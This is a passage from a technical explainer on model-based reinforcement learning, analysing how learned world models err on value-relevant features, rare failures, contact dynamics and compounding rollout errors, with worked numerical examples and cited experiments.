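The agents with video playing in order trained for three times as many steps as the others, and DreamerV3 still lost most of its performance on every task. However, these returns measure the whole agent, and a moving background can also make learning harder for reasons unrelated to errors on the features that determine value.

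### Choosing what to reconstruct

If reconstructing everything is the problem, one remedy is to reconstruct only what matters. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (Kim, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) did this with masks that mark the relevant parts of each image, such as the robot and the objects it handles. The agent still received the full image with its moving background, but during training the model had to reconstruct only the masked version.

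With moving backgrounds, ordinary DreamerV3 failed on all six control tasks. When perfect masks from the simulator removed the background from the images the model was trained to reproduce, it performed about as well on most of the tasks as an agent trained without distractions. The background was still present in the input, so most of the damage must have come from training the model to reproduce it.

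The exception was Cheetah Run, where the masked version did worse than the agent trained without distractions. Kim and colleagues suspect this happened because their mask included the robot's body but left out the ground, which may matter for predicting contact. A person who chooses the relevant features by hand can leave out ones that matter, just as training with the loss can.

When the masks came from an automatic segmentation model that missed part of the robot's body, the dynamics model learned to leave that part out too. Kim and colleagues then trained the dynamics model to predict the masks as well, and ignored the image loss at pixels that its prediction marked as relevant but the segmentation did not. This raised the return on Walker Run from 557 to 730.

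Attention-based methods try to learn the mask instead. STARWM learns which regions to attend to partly by predicting the agent's action from two consecutive images (inverse dynamics). A region that helps with this prediction probably contains something the agent controls. STARWM also favours regions that look similar from one frame to the next. It still reconstructs the whole image, but the reconstruction loss can't change where the model attends. A separate part of the network handles the background, and rollouts don't use that part.

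This works well for a robot's body but not for important objects that the agent doesn't control directly. In Ball-in-cup Catch, the agent moves a cup with a ball hanging from it on a string. STARWM lost track of the ball and, when the background video played in order, scored about as badly as DreamerV3. When Zhang and colleagues also trained the attention to predict reward, the return rose to about 300 with either background, still far below the 948 that STARWM reached without distractions.

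In *TaskSense*, Islam and Huber (2026) apply an attention mask to the image before encoding it, and reconstruct only the masked image. Their agent's average return on six tasks with random background frames was 490, compared with 397 for DreamerV3. Both agents scored close to zero on Hopper Hop, with returns of 1.9 and 0.7. Both scored above 960 on Walker Stand, so a moving background doesn't prevent high returns on every task.

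Filtering seems to lower performance when there are no distractions to filter out. In that setting, TaskSense averaged 708 and DreamerV3 averaged 777, with the largest gap on Walker Run (474 and 724). Islam and Huber describe this as matching DreamerV3, which is generous. In the same comparison for STARWM, STARWM averaged 794 and DreamerV3 averaged 826. This smaller gap could be partly chance, since it rests on three training runs per task.

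### What full reconstruction gets right

DreamerV3's returns with plain backgrounds are a serious objection to any general claim that reconstruction neglects the features that determine value. It scored at least 840 on four of the six tasks in the table while learning to reconstruct every pixel. Islam and Huber argue that standard benchmarks hide the problem because their backgrounds are static and the important objects dominate the scene. The two-feature example leads to the same prediction, since a loss that favours high-variance features is harmless when those features also determine value.

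Reconstruction also preserves information whose importance isn't yet apparent. Tomar, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Representations for Pixel-Based Control*, give the example of a walking robot whose reward depends only on the motion of its centre of mass. A model could predict that reward from the centre of mass alone and discard the joint angles and velocities, but the agent needs those to choose its actions. They also determine future rewards, so a model that keeps only what predicts the next reward can get the value wrong.

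Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained agents without reconstruction, using a latent state that had to predict the reward and the next latent state. Performance fell considerably when the reward predictor was a simple linear function, which may have forced the latent state to keep little beyond the reward. It fell further when they removed reward prediction. The model could then make its predictions trivially correct by giving every image the same latent state.

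Without a decoder, a model's performance can depend heavily on the kind of distraction. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, R2-Dreamer, a recent version of Dreamer without a decoder, scored 936 on Walker Walk when the background video played in order, but only 158 with random frames, well below DreamerV3's 517. In the environment with the geometric shape, probes could identify the shape from R2-Dreamer's latent state only 38% of the time, even before any rollout. Dropping reconstruction means the model is no longer trained to store the background, but it then needs another training signal to keep the shape.

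### Would a larger model fix it?

In the two-feature example, a model with enough capacity to represent both features predicts both, and the problem disappears. More generally, a model with enough capacity, data and training would recover the true transition probabilities, so its value estimates would be correct for every policy. On this view, neglect of important features is a limitation of small networks that will go away as networks grow.

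The extra capacity a model needs depends on what else there is to predict. Suppose a model keeps the features with the highest variance, and the one that determines value ranks 500th. Enlarging the model from 100 features to 400 steadily lowers the loss but does not improve the value estimate. Wei and colleagues note that limited capacity can leave some model error in complex environments, even with infinite data.

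A feature can also lose out when there is room for it, because training learns high-variance features first. Suppose each feature simply keeps its value from one step to the next, and the model predicts each one by multiplying its current value by a separate weight. The correct weights are both 1 and both start at 0. With squared error, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error in a weight by

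1 − 2η × variance

where η is the step size. With η = 0.001, the weight for x is within 1% of its correct value after 21 steps. The weight for y takes about 2,300. If training stops in between, the model neglects y even though nothing is competing with it. Modern optimisers that adjust the step size for each weight can narrow this gap, particularly when features don't share weights.

Dreamer's training loss, as well as its size, limits what the latent state contains. The loss penalizes information in the latent state that the model couldn't have predicted from earlier states and actions. Zhang and colleagues point out that the model can learn to ignore an unpredictable component when this penalty exceeds the improvement in reconstruction from encoding it. DreamerV3 waives the penalty below a small threshold, but above that threshold, a larger network doesn't change the trade-off.

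The experiments on small targets suggest that both the loss and the architecture matter. Ferraro and colleagues recovered the target by changing only its weight in the loss, so the original network was already large enough. Seo and colleagues recovered small objects while still reconstructing every pixel, so a better encoder and training procedure can help without changing what counts as relevant. Neither result isolates the effect of model size. Researchers could test that directly by training models of increasing size on the same data with the same loss, and measuring how quickly error falls on the feature that determines value compared with everything else.

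## Why are rare and abrupt transitions so often where the model is wrong?

Even a network with more than enough capacity can mispredict the transitions that matter most. The data may contain too few examples of them, the network may smooth over an abrupt change in the dynamics, or a situation may have several possible outcomes when the model can output only one.

### Failures that never appear in the data

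Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 on every step until it fails, which ends the episode, and that it fails with a probability of 0.2% per step. With γ = 0.99, its value is

1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.998) ≈ 83

The chance that 500 recorded transitions contain no failure is 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, a model fitted by counting gives failure a probability of zero, so it estimates the value as 100. Testing the model on the same data can't reveal the mistake, because it predicts every recorded transition correctly.

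Small samples can also make a model too pessimistic. The chance of two or more failures in 500 transitions is about 26%. With exactly two, the estimated failure rate is 0.4% and the estimated value is about 72. Bringing the chance of seeing no failures below 5% takes about 1,500 transitions, and estimating the failure rate to within roughly 10% takes about 50,000. If the robot can fail only in certain states, only transitions from those states count towards these totals.

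A model that misses the failures overestimates value more when the effective horizon is longer. With γ = 0.9, the model's estimate is 10 and the true value is 9.8. With γ = 0.999, the estimate is 1,000 and the true value is about 334.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model predicts rare events. *FeelWorld* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict both camera images and touch readings for a robot arm. Slips made up 0.93% of the data. The model classified 99.7% of test frames correctly as slip or no slip, but always predicting "no slip" would have scored about 99.1%. The model missed about 15% of the slip frames, and about 18% of its slip predictions were false alarms. The training loss gave slips extra weight, so these figures don't show how well ordinary training would do.

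*HiTac-WAM* (2026) describes another model that predicts touch. Slips occurred in 1.39% of frames, and the model's slip predictions had an average precision of 0.247, where chance is 0.0139 and a perfect score is 1. The model ranks risky moments far better than chance, but its developers don't treat its output as a calibrated alarm. A ranking may be enough to choose the safer of two grasps, but estimating a grasp's value requires the probability of a slip.

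### Contacts and falls

Most of a robot's motion is smooth, so similar states lead to similar next states, but contact is an exception. Suppose a robot landing from a jump stays upright, at a height of 1 m, if its speed is below 1 m/s, and otherwise falls flat, at a height of 0. A network fitted to a limited number of landings will usually learn a slope between these outcomes instead of a step. If the slope runs from 0.9 to 1.1 m/s, and the recorded speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 2 m/s, the model still accounts for about 97% of the variance in height. All its error lies within 0.1 m/s of the threshold, which is also where the value changes abruptly.

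The slope also makes the model predict states that never occur. At 0.95 m/s, it predicts a height of 0.75 m, a half-fallen posture that no real landing ends in. Voelcker, Liao and colleagues point out in *Value Gradient Weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that a critic's output is unreliable outside the states it was trained on. Its value estimate for the half-fallen robot could therefore be almost anything.

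*ContactNets* (2020) shows the same smoothing with a plain network fitted to a simulated impact. Stopping training early kept the network from fitting noise, but it also removed the jump.

Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021) isolated the effect of abruptness in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics* by simulating a 10 cm cube tumbling onto the ground and varying only the stiffness of the contact. They trained networks to predict the cube's next velocity from noisy measurements. Because noise makes a stiff impact harder to predict even for a perfect model, they subtracted the error that the true simulator made when given the same measurements. With plenty of data, the remaining training error was nearly ten times as large for the stiffest contact as for the softest. The gap between training and test error was also about ten times as large. Over 50-step rollouts, models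 of the stiff cube trained on 5,000 trajectories did worse than models of the soft cube trained on 50.

Limited network capacity probably doesn't explain the larger errors, because a search over three network sizes chose the smallest for every stiffness. Even the stiffest contact let the cube sink about 12 mm into the ground, so it was much softer than contact between real rigid objects. The experiment shows that abrupt contact makes prediction errors larger, but it had no actions or rewards, so it doesn't show how those errors affect value estimates.

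Ma and colleagues compared errors in different phases of the same manipulation tasks using LPIPS, which measures how much images differ in a neural network's features. V-JEPA 2, which predicts from video alone, had an error of 0.089 when the arm was moving freely and 0.127 around contact transitions, an increase of 43%. FeelWorld, which also uses touch, had errors of 0.046 and 0.055, an increase of about 20%. The smaller increase suggests that some of V-JEPA 2's extra error came from missing information, not from abruptness alone.

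Contact transitions are also uncommon. Across five manipulation tasks, *TacPAC* (2026) found that they accounted for 4.9% of the frames but 18.6% of the change in touch readings. A model may do worse on them because they are hard to predict or because it has seen few of them, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

Some evidence that contact affects an agent's performance comes from the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) studied a version of MBPO, a Dyna-style algorithm, in which 95% of the training data for the policy and critic came from one-step model predictions. With two changes to how the model was trained, MBPO solved five of the seven DeepMind Control Suite tasks it had failed, but not the two hopper tasks. The hopper's observations include a contact-force reading that jumps when its foot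 touches the ground. Without that reading, the repaired algorithm matched its model-free counterpart at standing, but not at hopping.

Every rollout was one step long, so compounding errors can't explain the failure. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil attribute it to the model's Gaussian output, which poorly represents a signal that changes abruptly. But removing the sensor didn't fix hopping, so contact is at most part of the explanation.

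Episode endings can be especially abrupt, because all future reward disappears at once. In *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024), an episode can end when any part of a simulated humanoid other than its feet touches the floor. The model predicts the probability that the episode ends at each step, and noise in these predictions can make value estimates vary widely.

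For example, suppose a robot earns 1 per step and has a value of 100 if it stays upright. If the planner ends the rollout whenever the predicted probability of a fall exceeds 50%, a prediction of 49% gives a value of 100 and a prediction of 51% gives a value of 1. The humanoid's planner instead scales down later rewards according to the predicted probability of termination, which would give values of about 51.5 and 49.5 here.

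### One prediction for two outcomes

Suppose a robot brakes near a ledge on wet ground. Its value is 80 if it stops short of the edge and 0 if it goes past. Half the time it stops 10 cm short, and half the time it slides 6 cm past, so the expected value is 40. A model trained with squared error predicts the average position, 2 cm short of the edge, which gives an estimated value of 80. If the slide instead took the robot 14 cm past the edge, the average position would be 2 cm past it and the estimated value would be 0. The robot never stops at either average position. More data and a larger network would only bring the prediction closer to the average.

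Averaging can also hide rare failures that do appear in the data. If a robot's torso is at 1 m when it stands and 0.2 m after a fall, and it falls on 0.2% of steps, its average height on the next step is 0.9984 m, which is clearly the height of a standing robot. A model that predicts the average therefore estimates the value as 100 instead of 83, even if its training data includes thousands of falls.

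Outcomes can appear to split at random even when the physics is deterministic. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that success in manipulation depends on grasp pose, friction and force, which images don't show. If two objects look identical but one is more slippery, a model given only images can't predict which one will slip.

Predicting a distribution instead of a single state can reduce the error. In the first ledge example, a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the real outcomes puts about 60% of its probability on the safe side. The estimated value is then 48, much closer to the true value of 40.

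A Gaussian has only one peak, however, and it can fail badly when the dangerous region lies between two safe outcomes. Suppose a car passes a post 1 m to its left or 1 m to its right with equal probability, and both outcomes are worth 80. The car would hit the post only if it came within 30 cm of the post's centre, and a collision is worth 0. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance gives a 24% probability to a collision that never occurs, which lowers the estimated value to 61. *Model-based micro-data reinforcement learning* (2021) compared several types of model and concluded that probabilistic models are needed when a system benefits from predictions with several peaks. It also stresses the need to handle uncertainty properly around discrete jumps.

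### When averaging does no harm

*Planning with Expectation Models* (Wan, Abbas and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of model. Distribution models give the probability of every outcome, sample models draw one outcome at random, and expectation models predict the average next state and reward. The average is much easier to learn than the full distribution. With m features, the average takes m numbers, but describing just how pairs of features vary together takes about m².

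They show that an expectation model loses nothing in policy evaluation if the value function is linear in the features. If V(s) = w · x(s), where x(s) is the list of features and w is a list of weights, then

E[w · x(s′)] = w · E[x(s′)]

The ledge example violates this condition because value is not linear in position. If the state were instead described by a feature that is 1 on the ledge and 0 off it, value would be linear in that feature. Its average of 0.5 would then give the correct expected value, 80 × 0.5 = 40. Whether averaging does harm therefore depends on which features describe the state.

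Wan and colleagues give an example with two binary features that each occur half the time but never together. Suppose a state is worth 10 when exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise, so the expected value is 10. If the two features always occurred together, each would still be present half the time, but the expected value would be 0. An expectation model gives the same output in both cases, so no value function applied to that output can be right in both. Adding a third feature that is 1 only when both others are present solves the problem.

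The model must still predict the averages correctly, and a linear model may be too simple to do so even when the value function is linear. In a two-state example, Wan and colleagues found that training on real transitions gave the value function a weight of 8.89, while training on the best linear model's predictions gave 0.953.

*Planning with Expectation Models for Control* (2021) shows that even with linear action values, an expectation model can give the wrong value when the agent chooses its next action by comparing those values. Suppose x is equally likely to be 1 or −1 in the next state. Going left is worth x, and going right is worth −x. The agent sees x before choosing, so it always gets 1. An expectation model predicts x = 0, where both actions are worth 0. Dyna's update has the same problem because it takes a maximum over next actions. When the action values are linear, replacing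 the outcomes with their average can lower the expected maximum but never raise it.

### Data from a different policy

A transition that is common under the evaluated policy can still be rare in the training data. Suppose a cautious policy enters risky states on 0.1% of steps, and a model trained on its data has an average one-step error of 1 in those states and 0.01 elsewhere. The model's average error on the training data is about 0.011. For a faster policy that spends 20% of its steps in the risky states, the average error would be 0.208, about 19 times as large. Jiang compares coverage to an effective sample size, meaning how much of the information in the data is relevant to the policy being evaluated. In this example, 10,000 training transitions include only about ten from the states where the two policies differ most.

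*Live in the Moment* (2022) provides evidence that this mismatch matters as an agent's policy changes during training. MBPO trains its model on data collected by a series of earlier policies but uses it to simulate the current policy. To check whether the model needed more training on recent data, researchers trained it to convergence at several points. On two simulated robots, this only slightly reduced the one-step error on the states visited in rollouts, so they concluded that the main cause of the error was the mismatch between the training data and the rollouts.

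Gaps in training data can make the effects of abrupt dynamics worse. *Data-efficient Model Learning and Prediction for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks* (2019) notes that predictions can go wrong where training data are thin, and that sparse, discontinuous data exaggerate the problem. A network can locate a jump fairly precisely from many examples on both sides, but if all the examples fall on one side, the data contain no evidence that the jump exists.

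The policy that collects the data also affects whether the model is too optimistic or too pessimistic. A skilled policy rarely fails, so a model trained on its data may miss the failures that a worse policy would cause. This is a particular concern with robot world models trained mostly on successful attempts. In a walking task, a random policy falls often but rarely gets far, so its data include many failures but few high-reward states. An agent that keeps collecting data can correct some optimistic errors by acting on them and recording what happens, which is impossible with a fixed dataset.

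### Do the largest errors fall where value is steepest?

There are good reasons to expect both prediction errors and steep changes in value at falls and failed grasps, but the evidence is indirect. Ma and colleagues measured error near contact but not how steeply value changes there. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil measured returns but not how the model's error at contact changed the value estimate.

The 43% increase in V-JEPA 2's error is also modest. In the earlier example, where a policy spends 1% of its occupancy in steep states, errors 43% larger in those states would raise the value error only from about 1 to about 1.2. Errors ten times as large would raise it to about 5.4. Parmar and colleagues found a tenfold gap between a stiff system and a soft one, which is not evidence of a tenfold gap between regions of the same system.

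Large model errors don't always occur where the value function is steep. A walking robot's foot hits the ground on every stride, and the exact velocity after each impact may be hard to predict. But if the policy can recover from small differences in velocity, errors at these impacts have little effect on value.

Value can also change sharply with small changes in state where the dynamics are smooth and the data are plentiful. Suppose an episode ends when a robot's torso drops below 70 cm, and the robot often crouches to 71 cm. Its height is no harder to predict there than anywhere else. But even if the evaluator uses the exact rule for ending the episode, a 2 cm error in the predicted height can end the simulated episode when the real one would continue.

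## How do errors grow when the model is rolled forward?

In a rollout, the model's prediction at each step becomes its input at the next, so every step after the first starts from a state that is already slightly wrong. Researchers call the resulting growth in error compounding error. How fast the error grows depends largely on whether the environment pulls nearby states together or pushes them apart.

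### A bound on the state error

Let f be the true dynamics and f̂ the model, both deterministic. Run the same sequence of actions through each from the same starting state, and let eₖ be the distance between the predicted state ŝₖ and the true state sₖ after k steps. A bound on eₖ needs two assumptions. The one-step error is at most ε wherever the rollout goes, and one step of the true dynamics makes the distance between two states at most L times as large. (L describes the dynamics here, not the value function.)

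The derivation compares both trajectories with what the environment would have done from the model's wrong state. Adding and subtracting f(ŝₖ, aₖ) gives

eₖ₊₁ ≤ ‖f̂(ŝₖ, aₖ) − f(ŝₖ, aₖ)‖ + ‖f(ŝₖ, aₖ) − f(sₖ, aₖ)‖ ≤ ε + L eₖ

Each step adds a new error of at most ε and stretches the old one by at most L. The error starts at zero, so it is at most ε after one step, ε + Lε after two, and in general

eₖ ≤ ε (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

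*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (Song, Wang and Li, 2026) proves the bound in this form. With ε = 0.01, it gives the following limits.

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.05 | 0.061 |
| 15 | 0.079 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 0.5 | 11.6 |

With L = 0.9, the bound never exceeds 0.1, because old errors shrink as the model adds new ones. With L = 1.1, it eventually grows by about 10% per step. Halving ε halves the bound, but at that rate the bound doubles in about seven steps, so a more accurate model helps surprisingly little.

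The error reaches the bound only if every one-step error points in the direction that the dynamics stretch most. Suppose instead that the state is a single number and the one-step errors are independent, average zero and have a typical size of 0.01. The typical error after 50 steps is then about 0.07 for L = 1 and 2.6 for L = 1.1. Real models fall between this independent case and the bound, since a network tends to make the same mistake in similar states.

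The assumption about ε has to hold at the states the model generates, and a test on held-out real transitions doesn't measure errors there. Adding and subtracting f̂(sₖ, aₖ) instead gives a bound that needs the one-step error only at real states. But L then has to describe how much the model stretches differences between states, and a network can stretch them much more than the environment does just outside its training data.

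### Unstable directions

Most systems stretch some differences and shrink others, which a single L doesn't capture. Suppose that when a cart balances a pole, small differences in the pole's tilt grow by 10% per step, while differences in the cart's speed shrink by 10%. If the model makes an error of 0.01 in each at every step, the error in speed stays below 0.1, but the error in tilt can reach 11.6 within 50 steps.

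Tilt also determines when the pole falls and the reward stops, so in balancing tasks errors build up in the direction that value depends on. The two one-step errors are equal in size and differ only in their consequences. In other tasks, an unstable direction may have no effect on value.

The policy can also change the growth factor. Suppose it counteracts 30% of the tilt it observes. Differences in tilt then shrink by 20% per step, and the error never exceeds 0.05. This correction works inside the model because the policy reacts to the predicted state. It disappears if an evaluator replays a fixed list of actions, as many planners do when scoring candidate plans. So the same model may be able to evaluate a good balancing policy over hundreds of steps but still be useless for comparing 50-step plans.

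### What drives compounding in experiments

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, tested which factors most affect how errors grow. They built linear systems with a three-number state and set the factor by which differences between states eventually grow or shrink per step. For each setting, they trained networks on 100 trajectories, then rolled them out with the recorded actions from another 100 and measured the errors.

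When the factor was well below 1, errors levelled off after a few steps instead of compounding, and among systems with factors below 0.25 the exact value made little difference. Accuracy fell quickly as the factor approached 1. Above 1, errors grew too fast to plot practically. Lambert and colleagues also compared models on three simulated robots. The error curves for cartpole and a quadrotor, both balancing tasks, were more like each other than like those for a robot arm. They concluded that the system's dynamics matter more than the type of network or how the data is normalised.

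Much of the error in the linear systems was irreducible because the effect of the actions changed at random from one trajectory to the next, so no network could learn it. Setting the actions to zero reduced the error about a hundredfold. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how a system propagates errors than of how networks create them.

These results also show how loose the bound can be for a stable system. L is the largest stretch in a single step, but a difference that the dynamics stretch once may shrink afterwards. For example, take a system with two coordinates, x and y, where

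next x = 0.5x + y

next y = 0.5y

Any difference between two states eventually dies away, but a single step can stretch it by up to 20.7% (L = 1.207) because a difference in y also feeds into x. With this L and ε = 0.01, the bound after 50 steps is about 590, while the actual error can never exceed about 0.053.

Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, report a similar gap for models whose state is a network of connected items, such as software tools and the tasks that depend on them. They estimated a worst-case growth factor from the density of the connections and the size of the model's weights. It ranged from 8.7 per step for a simple chain to 225 when every item was connected to every other item. Yet the typical error barely changed between steps 4 and 32 for all seven layouts. Rollouts diverged in five of 21 runs, but the factor did not predict which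 ones. All three runs diverged for a layout with a factor of about 24, and none did for the layout with a factor of 225.

The analysis also shows how errors in different parts of a state can increase each other. A model may have to predict both the items and the connections between them. Suppose each kind of error would shrink by 10% per step on its own, but a fifth of each is also added to the other at every step. Together they grow by 10% per step. Analyzing each part separately would miss this instability.

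### States that cannot occur

Long rollouts can also leave the training data altogether. The model may then generate a hallucinated state, which the environment might never produce, and the value estimate depends on whatever the reward function or critic outputs for that state.

*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) illustrates this with Shooter, a simple video game in which a spaceship fires at three targets. Each shot loses 1 point, a hit on the bullseye earns 20, and any other hit earns 10. The model predicts each pixel of the next frame from a patch of pixels around it in the current frame. In one version, the patch is too small to include the arriving bullet for some of the target's pixels, so the model gets those pixels wrong and draws an explosion with a shape that never appears in the game.

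A hand-written reward rule that detects the game's real explosions gives this frame a reward of 0. A reward of 20 would make more sense, because the bullet hit the bullseye in the rollout. A rule that gives 0 here and a rule that gives 20 can both be correct on every frame the game can produce, so we can't tell which is right from ordinary data. This means a reward function that is perfect in the environment can still be badly wrong inside the model.

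In 2017, Talvitie proposed training the dynamics model on its own predictions. The model and the environment start from the same state and receive the same actions. The model learns to predict the environment's next state from its own predicted state, even when that prediction is wrong. If its prediction has drifted 0.05 too high, it learns to return to the true trajectory instead of carrying the error forward.

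The guarantee for this method holds only if the environment is deterministic and actions don't depend on the current state. Otherwise, the two trajectories can separate by chance or because the policy acts differently in each, and training would penalise the model for differences that aren't its errors.

The 2018 experiments trained both the dynamics model and the reward function on either real states or states predicted by the model, and compared the results. The planner scored each action with 50 random rollouts of 20 steps. When the patch was large enough for perfect predictions, a dynamics model trained on real states worked about as well as a perfect model. Training it on its own predictions gave slightly worse results with the hand-written reward rule because the data were noisier.

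In another version of the game, the bullseyes moved from side to side. A single frame doesn't show which way they are moving, so the model couldn't predict them, though it had enough information to predict every other pixel. When the model was trained on real states, these errors spread through the rest of the frame during rollouts and the planner failed. The planner did much better when the model was trained on its own predictions.

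When the patch was too small, the model still drew explosions incorrectly after this training, so the hand-written rule gave no reward for hitting a target and the planner failed again. Talvitie then trained the reward function on the model's frames, pairing each one with the real reward at the same step. With this change, the planner did about as well as with a perfect model, although the explosions were still wrong.

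A bound in the same paper explains why this is possible. If the environment is deterministic and the actions are the same in both rollouts,

value error ≤ average of |r₀ − r̂₀| + γ |r₁ − r̂₁| + γ² |r₂ − r̂₂| + …

where rₜ is the real reward at step t and r̂ₜ is the reward in the model. State error doesn't appear in the bound at all. Shooter is a toy problem, and its reward is easy to read off the screen, so it says little about how well this would work for a robot. But it does show that impossible states need not ruin a value estimate if the reward function has learned what they stand for.

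A critic trained only on real states has the same weakness as the hand-written rule. In a five-step value expansion with γ = 0.99, the critic's output at the last predicted state has a weight of 0.95, so nearly all of its error there carries over to the estimate.

### Short rollouts from real states

The simplest precaution is to stop the rollout before the errors grow. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) builds its method, MBPO, on this idea. MBPO branches short model rollouts off real trajectories. It picks a real state from its stored experience, runs the current policy from there in the model for a few steps, and trains the policy and critic on the predicted transitions.

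Ten five-step branches produce as many transitions as one 50-step rollout. With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.1, the bound on the state error is 0.061 at the end of each branch, compared with 11.6 at the end of the long rollout. A branch can also start 200 steps into an episode without 200 steps of accumulated error.

Janner and colleagues began with a worst-case analysis that did not support even short rollouts, because it implied that an agent should always prefer real data from its earlier policies to simulated data from its current one. They call this overly pessimistic, since the worst case ignores how well a trained model generalizes to policies other than the ones that collected its data. When they added an empirical estimate of this generalization, the analysis could justify short rollouts. In their experiments, MBPO needed less real experience than earlier model-based methods and eventually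 performed as well as the best model-free methods.

Short branches allow heavy use of simulated data. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), once engineers trust the model, MBPO's updates often use 5 to 20 times as many simulated transitions as real ones.

Branches start from real states that earlier policies visited, and they can't go far from those states. If a new policy would reach an unfamiliar area only after 30 steps, five-step branches may never show it. Longer branches reflect the current policy better, but they also move the simulated data further from the real data, as *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) points out. Its method varies the length of MBPO's rollouts by state, using an estimate of where the model is trustworthy.

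Short rollouts don't reduce the one-step error, and the hopper experiments described earlier failed even with single-step rollouts. Short rollouts also rely on the critic to estimate the return after the last predicted state. Evaluating a policy without a critic requires running the model for the full episode.

### Linear theory and exponential errors

The simulation lemma seems to contradict the exponential bound. Its bound on value error, as a fraction of the largest possible value, grows only linearly with the effective horizon. Jiang adds that when an agent uses its estimates to choose a policy, the error in theory often grows quadratically for popular model-free methods but still linearly for model-based ones. On this view, model-based methods should suffer less from compounding errors than model-free ones, contrary to their reputation.

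Jiang tentatively attributes the problem to the one-step error rather than to how errors accumulate. A model with a tiny squared error can still misplace nearly all the probability, and the lemma then guarantees very little. Jiang cites Talvitie's impossible frames as evidence, because a model that misplaced little probability would generate real frames most of the time.

The impossible frames support only part of that explanation. They show that the models misplaced a lot of probability, but squared error wasn't the reason in the Shooter experiments, where the models learned a probability for each pixel. Those models failed because the patch was too small or because one frame didn't contain enough information. Likelihood training makes the lemma's error small only if some model in the class is close to the truth.

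The linear and exponential results are compatible because they measure error in different units. Suppose that the reward changes by at most 1 for each unit of distance between states, and add up the discounted reward errors along a rollout with fixed actions. The state-error bound then gives

value error ≤ γe₁ + γ²e₂ + γ³e₃ + … ≤ γ/(1−γ) × ε × 1/(1−γL)

as long as γL is below 1. The factor γ/(1−γ) is the linear growth in the value-error identity. The last factor, 1/(1−γL), is Timor and colleagues' limit on the slope of the value function, for fixed actions. A small change in the state has a large effect on value because later steps will stretch it, so the compounding is already inside the slope.

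With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the value error is at most about 9 for L = 0.9 and about 99 for L = 1. For L = 1.1, γL exceeds 1 and the sum diverges, so only the range of the rewards limits the error, to 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Song and Cai find the same threshold for planning. Their bound on the reward lost by planning with the model grows faster than linearly with rollout length once γ times the growth factor exceeds 1.

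Jiang is therefore right that one-step errors add up linearly when measured by their effect on value, although the same errors can grow exponentially when measured as distances between states. Compounding is still real. In an unstable system, a prediction error that looks negligible in centimetres can already have a large effect on value as soon as the model makes it.

### Predicting several steps at once

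Another way to limit compounding is to call the model less often. Song, Wang and Li train a model that takes the current latent state and a chunk of several actions and predicts all the resulting latent states in one call, so none of those predictions becomes the input for another. They tested the method on 19 tasks with a simulated humanoid.

The one-step model's error grew much faster along the rollout than the chunk models' errors, and the chunk models were more accurate throughout. But their errors also increased with chunk length. The agent earned the most reward with chunks of two and four steps and less with five, a drop that Song and colleagues attribute to prediction error.

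Chunking removes the model's repeated use of its own output, but it can't remove the instability of the environment. If the dynamics stretch differences between states by 10% per step, they stretch them by 61% over five steps, and a model that predicts five steps ahead has to learn that steeper function directly. It also has to cover more action sequences, since three possible actions give 243 sequences of five.

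Song and colleagues also tried a one-step model with their chunked policy. The return fell from 954 to 22 on the walking task and from 629 to 10 on the running task. These drops exaggerate the effect of prediction error. The method improves its policy by passing gradients back through the model, and doing so through repeated calls to the model makes training unstable, which the researchers blame for the collapse.

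Diffusion models, which turn random noise into data through a series of small corrections, can generate every step of a trajectory segment together. Foffano, Eriksson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Advantage-Guided Diffusion for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this drastically reduces the compounding of errors. Their method also steers generation towards actions that the agent's value estimates favour, and on simulated robots it sometimes doubled the return of the methods they compared it with. But one of those methods, PolyGRAD, also generates segments jointly, so any gain over it must come from the steering and is not evidence that joint generation reduces error.

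*SkyJEPA* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured compounding more directly, on a quadrotor drone. It compared a model that predicts the drone's physical state with one that encodes recent states and actions and predicts the next encoding. For each model, it divided the rollout error by the error when the model received the true past states at every step. A ratio of 1 means that feeding predictions back into the model adds no error.

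After 60 steps, or three seconds of flight, the ratio was about 2.4 for the physical-state model and 1.4 for the latent one. By then, the physical-state model's error was also growing about twice as fast, at 0.23 per step compared with 0.11. The latent model had the higher ratio for roughly the first ten steps, but Rao and colleagues consider the ratio unreliable when both errors are that small. They trained the latent model on 20-step rollouts, so some of its advantage may come from multi-step training.

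Converting the latent states back into positions and angles made a larger difference. The table gives the average errors in rollouts.

| Model | Position error | Angle error |
|---|---|---|
| Physical-state model | 8.80 m | 53.4° |
| Latent model, ordinary network as decoder | 5.56 m | 40.2° |
| Latent model, decoder with equations of motion | 1.43 m | 4.7° |

The equations of motion calculate position from velocity and rotation from angular velocity, and the network supplies corrections. A different latent model, trained by reconstruction, did almost as well with the same decoder, with errors of 1.53 m and 5.3°. Most of the improvement therefore came from building in known physics. Rao and colleagues did not test a physical-state model with the same equations built in, so it isn't clear how much the latent state adds to the equations.

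The outdoor flights show how much a planner gains from fresh measurements. The physical-state model's rollouts were off by almost 9 m on average, but the drone using it deviated from its intended path by an average of only 0.39 to 0.61 m. The controller plans at most a second ahead and restarts from the measured position at every step, so its errors have little time to grow. Someone who evaluates a policy entirely inside the model has no measured positions to restart from.

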